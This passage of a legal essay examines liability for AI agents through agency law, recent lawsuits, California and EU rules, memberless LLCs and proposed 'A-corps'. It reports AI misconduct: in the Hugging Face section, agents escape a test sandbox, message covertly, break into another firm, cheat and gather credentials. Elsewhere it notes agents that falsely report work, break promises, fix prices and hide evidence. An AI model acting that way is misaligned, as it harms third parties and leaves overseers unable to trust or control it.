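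Lior would apply the employer's rule to AI agents by analogy. On this view, an AI agent is an instrument with no money or legal responsibility of its own, and its human principal is strictly liable. To decide whether there was a wrong, a court could ask whether a human employee would have committed one by doing the same thing. O'Keefe calls this the fictive approach. It needs no new kind of legal actor, and people already talk this way when they say a chatbot infringed copyright.

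The approach works well for the wiped database, because we know how a competent clerk treats other people's files. It is harder to apply when no human could have done what the agent did. O'Keefe mentions agents that may soon split a task among copies of themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once or erase their own memory. The human standard may also be too low. If an agent can read a 10,000-page manual in a minute, a court should not excuse it for missing a warning on page 9,000 just because a human engineer would have missed it too.

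Some wrongs also require intent. Fraud, for instance, normally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so a law that depends on intent could leave the people who use them immune. They would judge those people by objective standards, such as reasonable care. Suppose a landlord's AI letting agent assures a tenant that a damp flat is dry. A court could ask whether a reasonable landlord would have let the AI answer such questions without checking its answers against the survey, and would not have to work out what the AI believed.

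This is the easiest reply for a court to adopt, because judges already apply standards of care to people and firms. But it moves away from vicarious liability, which often lets a tenant recover from the landlord for a human letting agent's dishonesty, however careful the landlord was. If an AI agent made a mistake instead, the tenant would have to prove carelessness. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes narrowing that difference by letting courts use a list of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule. Courts could then attribute the conduct to people or firms without making the system a legal person.

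The Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe works, has a more ambitious answer in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls for developers to design agents that refuse to break the law for their principals. To make sense of that instruction, it proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them any rights. An agent could then itself commit a wrong, and the employer's rule would apply to its principal. Legislators could also write duties that only AI agents have, such as keeping a record of every copy they start. The fictive approach cannot handle such a duty, because no human could break it.

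An AI agent with legal duties but no money could not pay damages, so the principal would still have to. A legislature could make the principal liable whenever the agent does something that would be wrong for a human, without giving the agent duties of its own. The stronger argument for giving agents duties is that developers need to know which rules to design their agents to follow.

### Scope, control and money

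The scope of the job is the next difficulty. *AB 316* (2025), by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, asks whether the owners of a rogue AI would claim that it had acted outside its duties. *Limpus* suggests that they would often lose, because an agent that uses a forbidden method to finish its task resembles the bus driver in that case, who blocked a rival to win passengers.

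An agent that obeys commands planted on a web page is more like a clerk whom a caller has tricked into sending money abroad. The clerk is still trying to do the job, so the employer would probably have to pay a third person who lost money through the clerk's carelessness. Skelton's case better fits an agent that copies itself to another company's computers to avoid deletion. If courts followed that case, the principal would be liable for an agent's clumsy mistakes but could escape liability when the agent had turned against the principal. That is tolerable with people, because Skelton went to prison and his colleagues could at least sue him, but the victim of an AI agent would have nobody else to sue. Legislators who adopt the employer's rule for agents should therefore leave out the exception for personal ends.

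The argument from control applies unevenly, since a retailer can switch its agent off but cannot retrain the model. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the view that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control. It also considers holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care than general-purpose ones, much as courts hold a surgeon to a higher standard than a passer-by. But a rich developer could avoid the higher standard by selling hospitals a general-purpose agent instead of building a specialised medical one.

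The argument from benefit applies more easily, since a firm that saves wages by using an AI agent instead of a clerk can be made to bear the risks of that work. The principal's ability to pay is less certain. Most employers have more money than their employees, but an AI agent's principal may be a student with a phone, or a small clinic that had as little choice of agent as the owners of the *China* had of pilot.

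Scope also decides whether a contract binds the principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that if the rule always favoured principals, they could keep their agents' profitable deals and disown the bad ones, and nobody would be willing to deal with an agent. A retailer that gives its AI agent an ordering account should therefore normally have to honour the agent's orders. But a supplier that receives an order for 40,000 chairs from a shop with twelve employees has good reason to doubt that the shop wants them. If it ships them without asking, it can hardly claim to have reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority.

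### What courts have decided

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

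Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It held that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal therefore did not need to decide whether a chatbot can do wrong, and its ruling does not show that the employer's rule covers software. The ruling also does not bind other courts, and an agent that acts on strangers' computers is harder to describe as part of its owner's website.

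The alleged agent in *Mobley v. Workday* is a company, Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says employers using the software rejected him more than a hundred times, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. American discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was an agent because employers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. The judge warned that treating software and human decision-makers differently would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws". In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The rulings matter for AI agents because they mean that a supplier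 that takes over a customer's decision can be liable alongside the customer.

Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers for themselves, but the court regarded the summaries as an expression of the company's own business.

Amazon's suit over Perplexity's shopping agent is the closest to a case about a true agent. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, ruling that a customer's permission to enter an account did not amount to Amazon's permission. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The parties argued about who could authorise the agent to log in, as Perplexity had designed it to do, and nobody blamed the software itself.

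### What legislators have decided

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, was introduced by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell as AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

The technology industry group TechNet argued that the bill would create strict liability for anything connected with AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill only removed a theoretical defence, which nobody seemed to have used in California. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, still allows a defendant to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A retailer may still argue that no reasonable retailer could have expected what happened, though it may not defend itself by saying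 that the agent did it. The plaintiff still has to prove that the retailer did something wrong or that some other rule makes it liable.

The European Union has chosen to treat software as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The directive has several features that matter for AI agents:

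- A court must consider a product's ability to keep learning when it decides whether the product was defective.
- A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise from updates within its control.
- If a defendant refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. It may also do so when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.
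- Software that its makers supply free and open-source, outside any commercial activity, falls outside the directive.

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, or loss of data that they do not use for work at all. A patient injured by a defective medical agent could claim from the manufacturer, but the supplier with the wiped database could not, because it is a company and its data are for business. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. Such a supplier therefore depends on ordinary national law of negligence and contract.

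### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had relaxed some of their usual safeguards but meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck on their tasks found ways to get online and exchange messages, and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably unauthorized". Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had obtained it. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores.

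There had been warnings before the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and had reached the internet. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what the messages meant. Their staff fixed the faults they had found, and testing resumed. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

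Two lawsuits followed in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued on 29 September, alleging that OpenAI had broken California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public and creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. He wants a judge to order changes and take away any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

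The theories lead to different defendants:

| Theory | What the claimant or prosecutor would have to show | Whom it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's rule by analogy (Lior) | A human tester who did this would have committed a wrong while doing OpenAI's work | The OpenAI company that ran the test |
| An objective standard (Ayres and Balkin) | OpenAI tested or supervised its models without reasonable care | That company and anyone else whose carelessness contributed |
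| Duties for AI agents (O'Keefe and colleagues) | The agents broke a duty of their own while serving OpenAI | The same company, but only after a change in the law |
| American corporate crime | Employees committed the crime, perhaps with their knowledge added together | The company and any guilty employee |
| English corporate crime | A director or senior manager committed the crime | The company and that manager |
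| The EU directive | A defective product on the market injured a person or private property | Nobody |

The employer's rule would fit the early part of the break-in well. The agents resemble the driver in *Limpus* because they were trying to pass OpenAI's test, by methods that OpenAI had tried to prevent. It makes no difference that OpenAI gained nothing, since the bus company gained nothing from the overturned bus either. It is less clear how the rule applies to later events. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". OpenAI could compare that agent with Skelton, but Skelton was pursuing a vendetta against his employer, while the agent was helping other OpenAI agents to cheat.

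The state's case rests on what people at OpenAI did. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says the break-in involved actions "that no human directed". Both statements can be true, because a person can foresee an attack without directing it, as when a zookeeper leaves a lion's gate open.

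This is close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend. It also looks like the safest way to win, because the judge would not have to decide whether software can commit a wrong. The warnings in May would be important evidence. OpenAI's best answer may be that agents had never combined this way before, which is relevant to what it could have foreseen.

LASST has a harder task because the computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission or causes somebody else to. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the agents acted autonomously, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. It could try to combine what the team saw in May with what the managers knew in July, as the jury did with the knowledge of the Bank of New England's employees. Even then, it might show only that OpenAI knew agents had reached the internet, not that it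 knew they would enter Hugging Face. If a court instead counted the agents' own reasoning as OpenAI's knowledge, the remark about an unauthorised attack would be damaging, but no American court is known to have done so.

LASST also has to explain why it is the right plaintiff. Its computers were not the target, so it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public. Section 1714.46 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI could argue that a briefing is not that kind of harm. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said that it was not taking action. Neither suit asks for damages for Hugging Face. Vicarious liability has little effect when the victim prefers not to sue, perhaps because it does business with the defendant's industry. A public official may then be the only one with a reason to sue.

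Both suits name OpenAI Group PBC, the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. As *Salomon* shows, control alone would not make the Foundation liable under the employer's rule. The state would have to prove that the Foundation itself took part. California also sued "Does 1-100", placeholders for people or companies whose role it may discover later. By contrast, in an earlier suit over ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General asked the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for his alleged recklessness.

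### When nobody fits the employer's place

#### Several firms behind one act

At Hugging Face, one company built the models, set the task and ran the computers. More often, one company develops the model, a second builds an agent on it and a third deploys the agent. The law firm Jones Walker, in its summary of Gervais and Nay's article, lists developers, deployers, integrators and users as parties that might have to answer for the agent's conduct.

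Employers have long lent workers to one another. In 1946 the House of Lords decided a case about a Liverpool harbour board that had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores. The driver carelessly injured a man. The stevedores told the driver what to lift, but only the board could tell him how to work the crane, so the Lords held the board liable. The hire contract had called the driver the stevedores' servant, but the Lords held that the contract could not settle who was liable to the injured man. In 2005 the Court of Appeal went further and held two firms liable for one worker, who had crawled through a duct and broken a sprinkler pipe, flooding a factory. Both his employer and the firm supervising him on site could have stopped him.

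A developer that runs its model on its own servers is in a similar position to the harbour board, because it controls how the model works while its customer tells the agent what to do. The 2005 decision suggests that both should be liable to the victim and divide the damages between themselves afterwards. A clause in the developer's licence that puts all liability on the customer would then affect only that division. Shared liability works for two or three firms with a shared task, but works badly when a thousand agents from different firms each contribute an individually harmless step, because no firm supervised the others.

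#### No known principal

The employer's rule helps a victim only if someone can trace the agent to an employer. The search may fail if the agent has been forgotten or a criminal runs it on hijacked computers. Section 1714.46 helps a little because it also applies to those who developed or modified the AI, so a victim may be able to sue the developer when the user is unknown. But the victim must still show that the developer was at fault or sold a defective product. Britain has a better solution for hit-and-run victims, many of whom are compensated by the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund. An equivalent for AI agents would need a large group of insured operators to pay for it.

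#### Harm that nobody could foresee or prevent

A negligent firm is generally liable only for the kinds of harm it should have foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because its agent caused the harm in a new or obscure way. That seems right, because a developer that knows its agents break through barriers can foresee a break-in without knowing which flaw they will use. If courts required developers to foresee the exact method, owners of the cleverest agents would face the least liability, because those agents' methods are the hardest to predict.

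Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability when harm remains even after everyone has taken proper care. Suppose an agent saves a retailer £30,000 a year but, despite every reasonable precaution, causes other people an average of £50,000 of harm a year. Under a negligence rule, the careful retailer pays nothing, so it keeps using the agent even though the harm exceeds the savings by £20,000 a year. Under the employer's rule, it expects to pay £50,000 a year, so it stops using the agent.

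The employer's rule can be useful even when the principal cannot make the agent safer, because the principal can decide how much to use it. Lior makes a similar point about keeping an AI agent's activity at the right level. But the retailer in this example cannot fix the model, so its liability will lead to a safer model only if it can identify and buy from developers that sell safer agents, or make its current developer share the cost.

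## Companies run by software

An employer's liability doesn't help the victim of a business that has no people in it. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined such a business in 1986, and *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes 2021) retells his story. Personless Corporation makes widgets, sells shares to the public and hires professional managers. It then buys back all its shares, dismisses its staff and leaves every decision to computers. Dan-Cohen thought the change would hardly affect its legal status, because it could still own factories and enforce its contracts. Scholars often dismissed the story as implausible. But American company law has become much more flexible since 1986, and one law professor argues that anyone can now set up a similar business.

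### The company with no members

Many small American businesses are limited liability companies, or LLCs. An LLC's owners are called members, and a private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how they run it. Unlike a Delaware corporation, an LLC does not need a board of human directors.

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, pointed out that Bitcoin already let software hold and spend money without a bank account, and suggested that an LLC with no members could give such software a legal form. In 2015 Bayern set out a method with four steps:

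1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder leaves.

The LLC would still own its property, and the software's decisions would commit it to contracts. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) explains that this is possible because an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to anything outsiders can observe, including a program's output. The software does not need to be sophisticated. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) gives the example of an online broker that sells computing time. The LLC would need some way to hire a lawyer, since a defendant that ignores a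 lawsuit usually loses by default, but the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

Matthew Scherer, who compared AI systems with wolves and companies, thinks the plan fails at the fourth step because courts would not let an LLC continue without members. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the same statute gives an LLC time to find a new member after it loses its last one, so an LLC can evidently exist without members for a while. Virginia's statute even provides for an LLC that has no members when it is formed.

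The time limits are a bigger obstacle. Under a model statute that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, although Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. A sceptical judge could still question whether a company without members has an operating agreement. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Wyoming Limited Liability Company Act and Close LLC Supplement* defines an operating agreement as the agreement "of all the members", including a sole member, and the company has no members after the fourth step. Bayern's general answer is that legislators do not use definitions to lay down rules. Bayern adds that the one-person company was once a loophole too. Aron Salomon needed six relatives to hold a share each, but today he could register his company alone.

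A founder who doubts this could instead create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Another option is to pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to vote against everything. The strangers would own the company but could not interfere with the software. A court can dissolve a deadlocked company if a member asks, but rarely does. According to Bayern, one permissive state would be enough, because American courts generally decide disputes about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed.

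No court is known to have ruled on any of these designs. The pair of LLCs looks the hardest to challenge, because each LLC owns the other and so has the member that the statute seems to require. To reject the arrangement, a judge would have to explain why a company may own another company but these two may not own each other.

### A warning about control

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, largely accepts Bayern's reading of the statutes and finds it alarming. LoPucki argues in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that governments could not effectively regulate software's control of companies. American states do not know who controls the companies they register, so they cannot tell which ones have no human in charge. A company can also move quickly to another state or country. And because governments compete for registrations, in the race that Justice Brandeis described, one of them would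 probably accept software-run companies that others had turned away. LoPucki warned again in 2021 that such entities could hide what they were while they traded, grew rich and did harm.

The American government has since made the first problem worse. Congress had required most companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

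LoPucki's argument is weaker once the company tries to do business. American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before they open an account. Software running a memberless LLC would have to lie to the bank, find a careless one or rely on cryptocurrency. Human criminals already do all three, so the danger is real, but the software would have to do more than deceive the clerk who registers companies.

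### Organisations run by code

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, have tested part of this in practice. Their participants usually vote with digital tokens, and programs on a blockchain, called smart contracts, carry out the results. In 2021 Wyoming allowed DAOs to register as a kind of LLC, which gave their members limited liability. Founders had to identify the smart contracts publicly, and somebody had to be able to update them. A DAO that did nothing for a year would dissolve.

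Ooki DAO shows what can happen without registration. Its founders had run software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money, a business that American law restricts to registered firms. In 2021 they handed control to token holders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such trading, said they had hoped to put the business beyond the commission's reach. In September 2022 the commission fined the founders and their company $250,000 and sued the DAO. Because the DAO had no office, the commission delivered the lawsuit through the help box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

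Judge William Orrick accepted this and ruled that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, a group with a common purpose that claimants can sue under its own name. Nobody came to court to defend it, so in June 2023 he gave judgment by default, imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website to close. In a separate case over a theft from the same organisation's users, another Californian judge let the victims argue that the token holders were partners, which would make each of them liable for all the organisation's debts.

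The founders' attempt to do without a company therefore left the participants more exposed to liability than shareholders would have been. Both judges could consider whether the people who held the votes were liable. Bayern's LLC would have no such people, so a victim could claim only against the company's assets.

The best-known businesses that AI agents have run since 2025 have also answered to people. That year Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let the AI model Claude manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, but the shop was not a separate company. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, whose chief executive and staff were AI agents. They reported progress on work they had not done, and once chatted about a company outing until they used up the credit that paid for them to run, which Ratliff had to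 replenish. Argentina's bill for automated companies would have gone further, but the government agreed that a person must be responsible for each company.

### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib share LoPucki's fear of AIs that nobody can trace, but their remedy is to give AIs their own companies, with named human owners. They call these algorithmic corporations, or A-corps. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) similarly proposes housing an AI in an operating company that could own assets and answer in court. Curtis Karnow had already proposed a registry for software agents in 1996, as Turner notes in *Robot Rules* (2019). The registry would certify an agent by placing a unique encrypted warranty inside it.

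An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owners would appear on a public register, and a sale of the company would take effect only once the buyer recorded it, as with land sales in many places. AIs would run the business day to day.

#### One master key and many tokens

The human owner gives an AI manager a master key, a secret number that lets it do anything the A-corp may lawfully do. The manager can then issue tokens, which are digital passes that carry only some of its powers. Arbel and colleagues return to their story about the home internet connection, in which Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. With an A-corp, Claude could divide up the work like this:

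- Copy 1 may inspect the network settings but not change them.
- Copy 5 may look into paid services but not buy any without permission.
- Copy 12 may spend up to $100.
- A GPT model from another company may read the settings and give advice, and nothing else.

If copy 12 tries to buy a $150 router, the shop's computer checks the copy's token against the register and refuses the sale, as it would refuse a credit card over its limit. Arbel and colleagues expect this check to take a fraction of a second. The shop does not have to learn who owns the A-corp, but an investigator could trace the token to the master key and then to the owner.

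Every act taken under the key or one of its tokens counts as the A-corp's own. An A-corp could not escape a bad contract by arguing, as the Ashbury company did, that it had no power to make it. Nor could it deny responsibility for a copy's acts, as Morrisons did for Andrew Skelton's. If the manager gives wide powers to an AI that spends the money on something else, the A-corp bears the loss. This rule is harsher than the law on human employees, but it gives the manager a reason to hand out tokens carefully. It also spares courts from deciding how many AIs took part.

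The scheme suits contracts much better than break-ins. Arbel and colleagues write that without the certificate, the A-corp has legally "done nothing". But an agent can break into a hospital's computers without showing a certificate, and a cunning one would avoid showing it. If certificates were the only accepted proof, the worst acts could not be attributed to anyone. The register would need a second rule letting victims use other evidence, such as a cloud company's bills, to prove that an A-corp's agents were responsible.

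Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian cannot check a self-driving van's token before it hits him, and a money launderer would prefer an agent without one. They would eventually require AI agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and require businesses to check the agents' registration. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. They would accept a rule limited to fields such as finance and health care as a start.

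#### How scarcity might produce a single actor

Arbel and colleagues use the term thin identity for what the human owners provide. They also claim that A-corps would produce thick identity, meaning an AI actor that pursues steady goals and responds to penalties, without anyone having to look inside the software. They start from what they call the resource constraint, which is that an AI needs computing power and usually money, whatever its goal. If the A-corp holds both, the AI that manages it has reason to protect them.

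Suppose an AI manager has to book a flight to Istanbul, and a copy of the same model that has to book one to Copenhagen offers to help. The manager would be foolish to share the master key, because the copy might spend the money on the wrong flight. But the manager could let the copy compare taxi fares to the airport, and give it more to do if it proved reliable. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share full control only with AIs whose goals match their own. Managers who choose badly will waste their A-corp's money, and the A-corp will fail. Over time, the surviving A-corps should behave like single actors, and a court that fines one should reach the AIs responsible for its conduct.

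This is an ingenious way to avoid the problem of counting AIs, but competition favors A-corps that keep their money, whether or not they obey the law. An A-corp that defrauds its customers and is rarely caught may outlast an honest rival. The process also takes time, and a developer may replace the model that manages an A-corp before the model's bad behavior has lost the company much money.

The need to buy computing power may be becoming a weaker constraint on AIs. Arbel and colleagues argue that a copy of a model hidden somewhere on the internet is harmless until someone runs it, and that sellers of computing power would prefer customers with an A-corp. But Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of October 2026 on models that may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. An AI that could run on ordinary computers it had broken into would not need to buy computing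 power, so freezing its A-corp's account would cost it money without stopping it.

#### Why the owners would have limited liability

Arbel and colleagues would limit the liability of an A-corp's human owners to what they had invested. They argue that owners would still have something to lose, and that courts could pierce the veil when an owner underfunded the A-corp or treated its funds as his own. Owners who ordered a wrong, or carelessly built the AI that committed it, would be liable in the ordinary way. They think making owners pay for harm that no human could practicably have prevented would deter nobody. Limited liability would also encourage people to register.

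The argument about deterrence leaves out the owner's choice of how many agents to use. Full liability would influence that choice, just as the employer's rule does. The argument about encouragement is better, but it applies mainly while registration is voluntary, because owners need no reward for having an A-corp once the law requires one. Arbel and colleagues say that legislators could later increase owners' liability, or even make it unlimited, if experience supported doing so.

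### Fifty agents in fifty companies

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes the economic case against limited liability for AIs in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca's first concern is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them and keep little money in each.

An operator might have 50 trading agents that each need $1 million to trade with, under a law that requires every A-corp to hold at least $1 million. If all the agents work for one A-corp, someone harmed by any of them can claim against $50 million. If each agent has its own A-corp, the operator has invested the same $50 million and still obeys the law, but the victim can reach only $1 million. A victim who suffered $20 million of harm would then be left $19 million short. The New York taxi owners limited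 their liability in the same way, by putting only two taxis in each company.

Arbel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that registering and funding each new A-corp costs money, and that a business split into many pieces is awkward to run. They point out that the telephone company AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

Whether the cost of capital discourages splitting depends on how much money the agents need anyway. In the example it does not, because every agent already needs $1 million. If each needed only $20,000, one A-corp could cover all 50 agents with the $1 million minimum, while 50 separate A-corps would need $50 million. At a return of 5%, tying up the extra $49 million would cost the operator $2.45 million a year, which would probably be enough to discourage splitting. But the same minimum would shut out a shopkeeper who wanted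 a single agent with $20,000 to spend.

AT&T's example is less reassuring than it looks, because an operator doesn't need a separate company for each agent. Zucca finds that entities with a few units each keep most of the protection. If the operator formed ten A-corps with five agents and $5 million in each, the victim of the $20 million harm could recover $5 million. The operator would avoid $15 million of the loss, compared with $19 million with 50 A-corps, and would have only ten companies to manage. The quick digital register that Arbel and colleagues want would make managing them even easier.

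#### When every agent fails at once

Zucca's second objection rests on the risk that agents sharing a model will all fail together, which would also be a problem for a mutual insurance pool. If a defect made each of the 50 trading agents cause $20 million of harm on the same morning, the total would be $1 billion, and the operator's $50 million would cover 5% of it no matter how many companies held the money.

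Zucca proposes two main changes to liability. Entities under common control would be liable for harm that any of them caused. Developers would be liable for harm caused by defects in their models and would have to hold capital to pay for it. The table shows how much the victims would receive in each case, assuming that the developer can pay and that a defect in its model caused the harm.

| Arrangement | One agent causes $20 million of harm | All 50 cause $20 million each |
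|---|---|---|
| One A-corp | $20 million | $50 million |
| Fifty A-corps | $1 million | $50 million |
| Fifty A-corps that answer for one another | $20 million | $50 million |
| The same, with the developer also liable | $20 million | $1 billion |

Pooling removes the advantage of splitting but does not address the shared defect, for which victims need compensation from the developer. The A-corp's public register would make pooling much easier to enforce, provided it recorded who really controlled each company. The pooling part of Zucca's remedy therefore fits well with the scheme Zucca criticises.

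Zucca compares the present arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells the right to the repayments. The developer, like the lender, creates a risk and passes it on. The victims are like investors who never agreed to invest and could not set a price. Securitisation rules make the lender keep at least 5% of the risk, so that it has some reason to lend carefully. In the example, 5% of the $950 million that the operator leaves unpaid is $47.5 million. Zucca argues that a developer would need to bear nearly all of the $950 million to take proper care. If nobody can observe its safety work, it would need to bear the full $1 billion, presumably because customers will not pay extra for safety they cannot see.

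This may require more money than any developer has. If a thousand operators of the same size used the defective model, the harm would reach $1 trillion. The developer would then be judgment-proof too, with a much larger shortfall that no rule about who pays could cover.

#### What a solvency rule rewards

Legislators might try to solve this by copying insurance regulation. European insurers must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of staying solvent over a year. Zucca warns that such a rule can do almost nothing to encourage efforts to prevent rare, shared failures.

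Suppose the $1 billion failure has a 0.4% chance of happening each year. Because that is below 0.5%, the failure falls outside the 99.5% standard, and the rule requires no capital for it. A precaution that costs $1 million a year would halve the chance to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $4 million a year to $2 million, so the precaution is worth its cost. But it would not reduce the required capital, which is already zero for this risk. An operator with only $50 million to lose would reduce its expected losses by just $100,000 a year and would not take the precaution, while a developer that had to pay the whole $1 billion would reduce its expected losses by $2 million a year.

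The rule can also reward an improvement out of proportion to the danger it removes. Reducing the chance of a failure from 0.6% to 0.4% would bring it below the threshold and release all the capital held against it, although the chance would have fallen by only a third. Zucca therefore wants regulators to judge capital rules by the care they encourage as well as by whether firms stay solvent. For a shared defect, that could mean basing part of the developer's charge on the expected harm, so that every reduction in the chance of failure would save the developer money.

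### Does losing money deter an AI?

Zucca's remedies work on humans and firms, which have familiar reasons to avoid losses. Arbel and colleagues also want to deter the AI that manages the A-corp. To deter it, the law must make the AI lose something it would otherwise have used.

The AI may not lose anything, because the money belongs to the A-corp and the A-corp belongs to a human. Arbel and colleagues admit that an owner could pay out all the profits as dividends and close the company. They suggest that a sensible owner might instead pay a successful AI a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the assets on its own goals, but many owners would probably prefer an AI that works without one.

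Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation to show that AIs respond to penalties. Visitors can change the legal consequences and watch language models change their choices. The simulation is useful evidence that a model can follow an explicitly stated incentive, but weaker evidence of how an agent would behave in the middle of a long task, when the penalty is uncertain and months away.

Claude's shop was a more realistic test, although it used an early model by the standards of late 2026. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It could describe the loss correctly, and when an employee questioned the discounts it announced that it would stop, but within days it was offering them again.

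Later models have protected their money much better, sometimes dishonestly. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that it had told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance in a simulated vending business. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and it agreed prices with competitors. Arbel and colleagues themselves cite research in which trading agents learned, without being asked, to push up a share's price and then sell. A fine might deter an AI that protects its company's balance in this way, but it might also lead the AI to hide the evidence.

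An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could give several hundred copies of the same agent identical simulated companies, and let each earn more by cheating strangers. They would divide the copies into four groups:

1. Cheating has no consequences.
2. A court sometimes discovers the cheating and takes ten times the gain from the agent's own company.
3. The court takes the same sum from somebody else's company.
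4. The agent learns that cheating is illegal, but nobody pays anything.

If only the second group cheated less than the first, that would be good evidence that losing its own company's assets deters the agent. If the fourth group behaved equally well, the agent would be obeying the law without needing a penalty, and the case for giving it assets would be much weaker. If the third group improved, that would suggest that mentioning a court was enough to reduce cheating. The researchers would also have to count false records and deleted logs, because the agent might respond to a penalty by hiding its cheating instead of cheating less.

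Agents may behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results would need checking against real businesses. A regulator could require a randomly chosen group of A-corps to keep more money at risk than the rest, then compare the harm each group caused over the following year. It would have to compare A-corps that used the same model and did similar work. It would also have to look at how much their owners supervised them, because harm might fall only because the humans had become more careful.

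## Between thing and person

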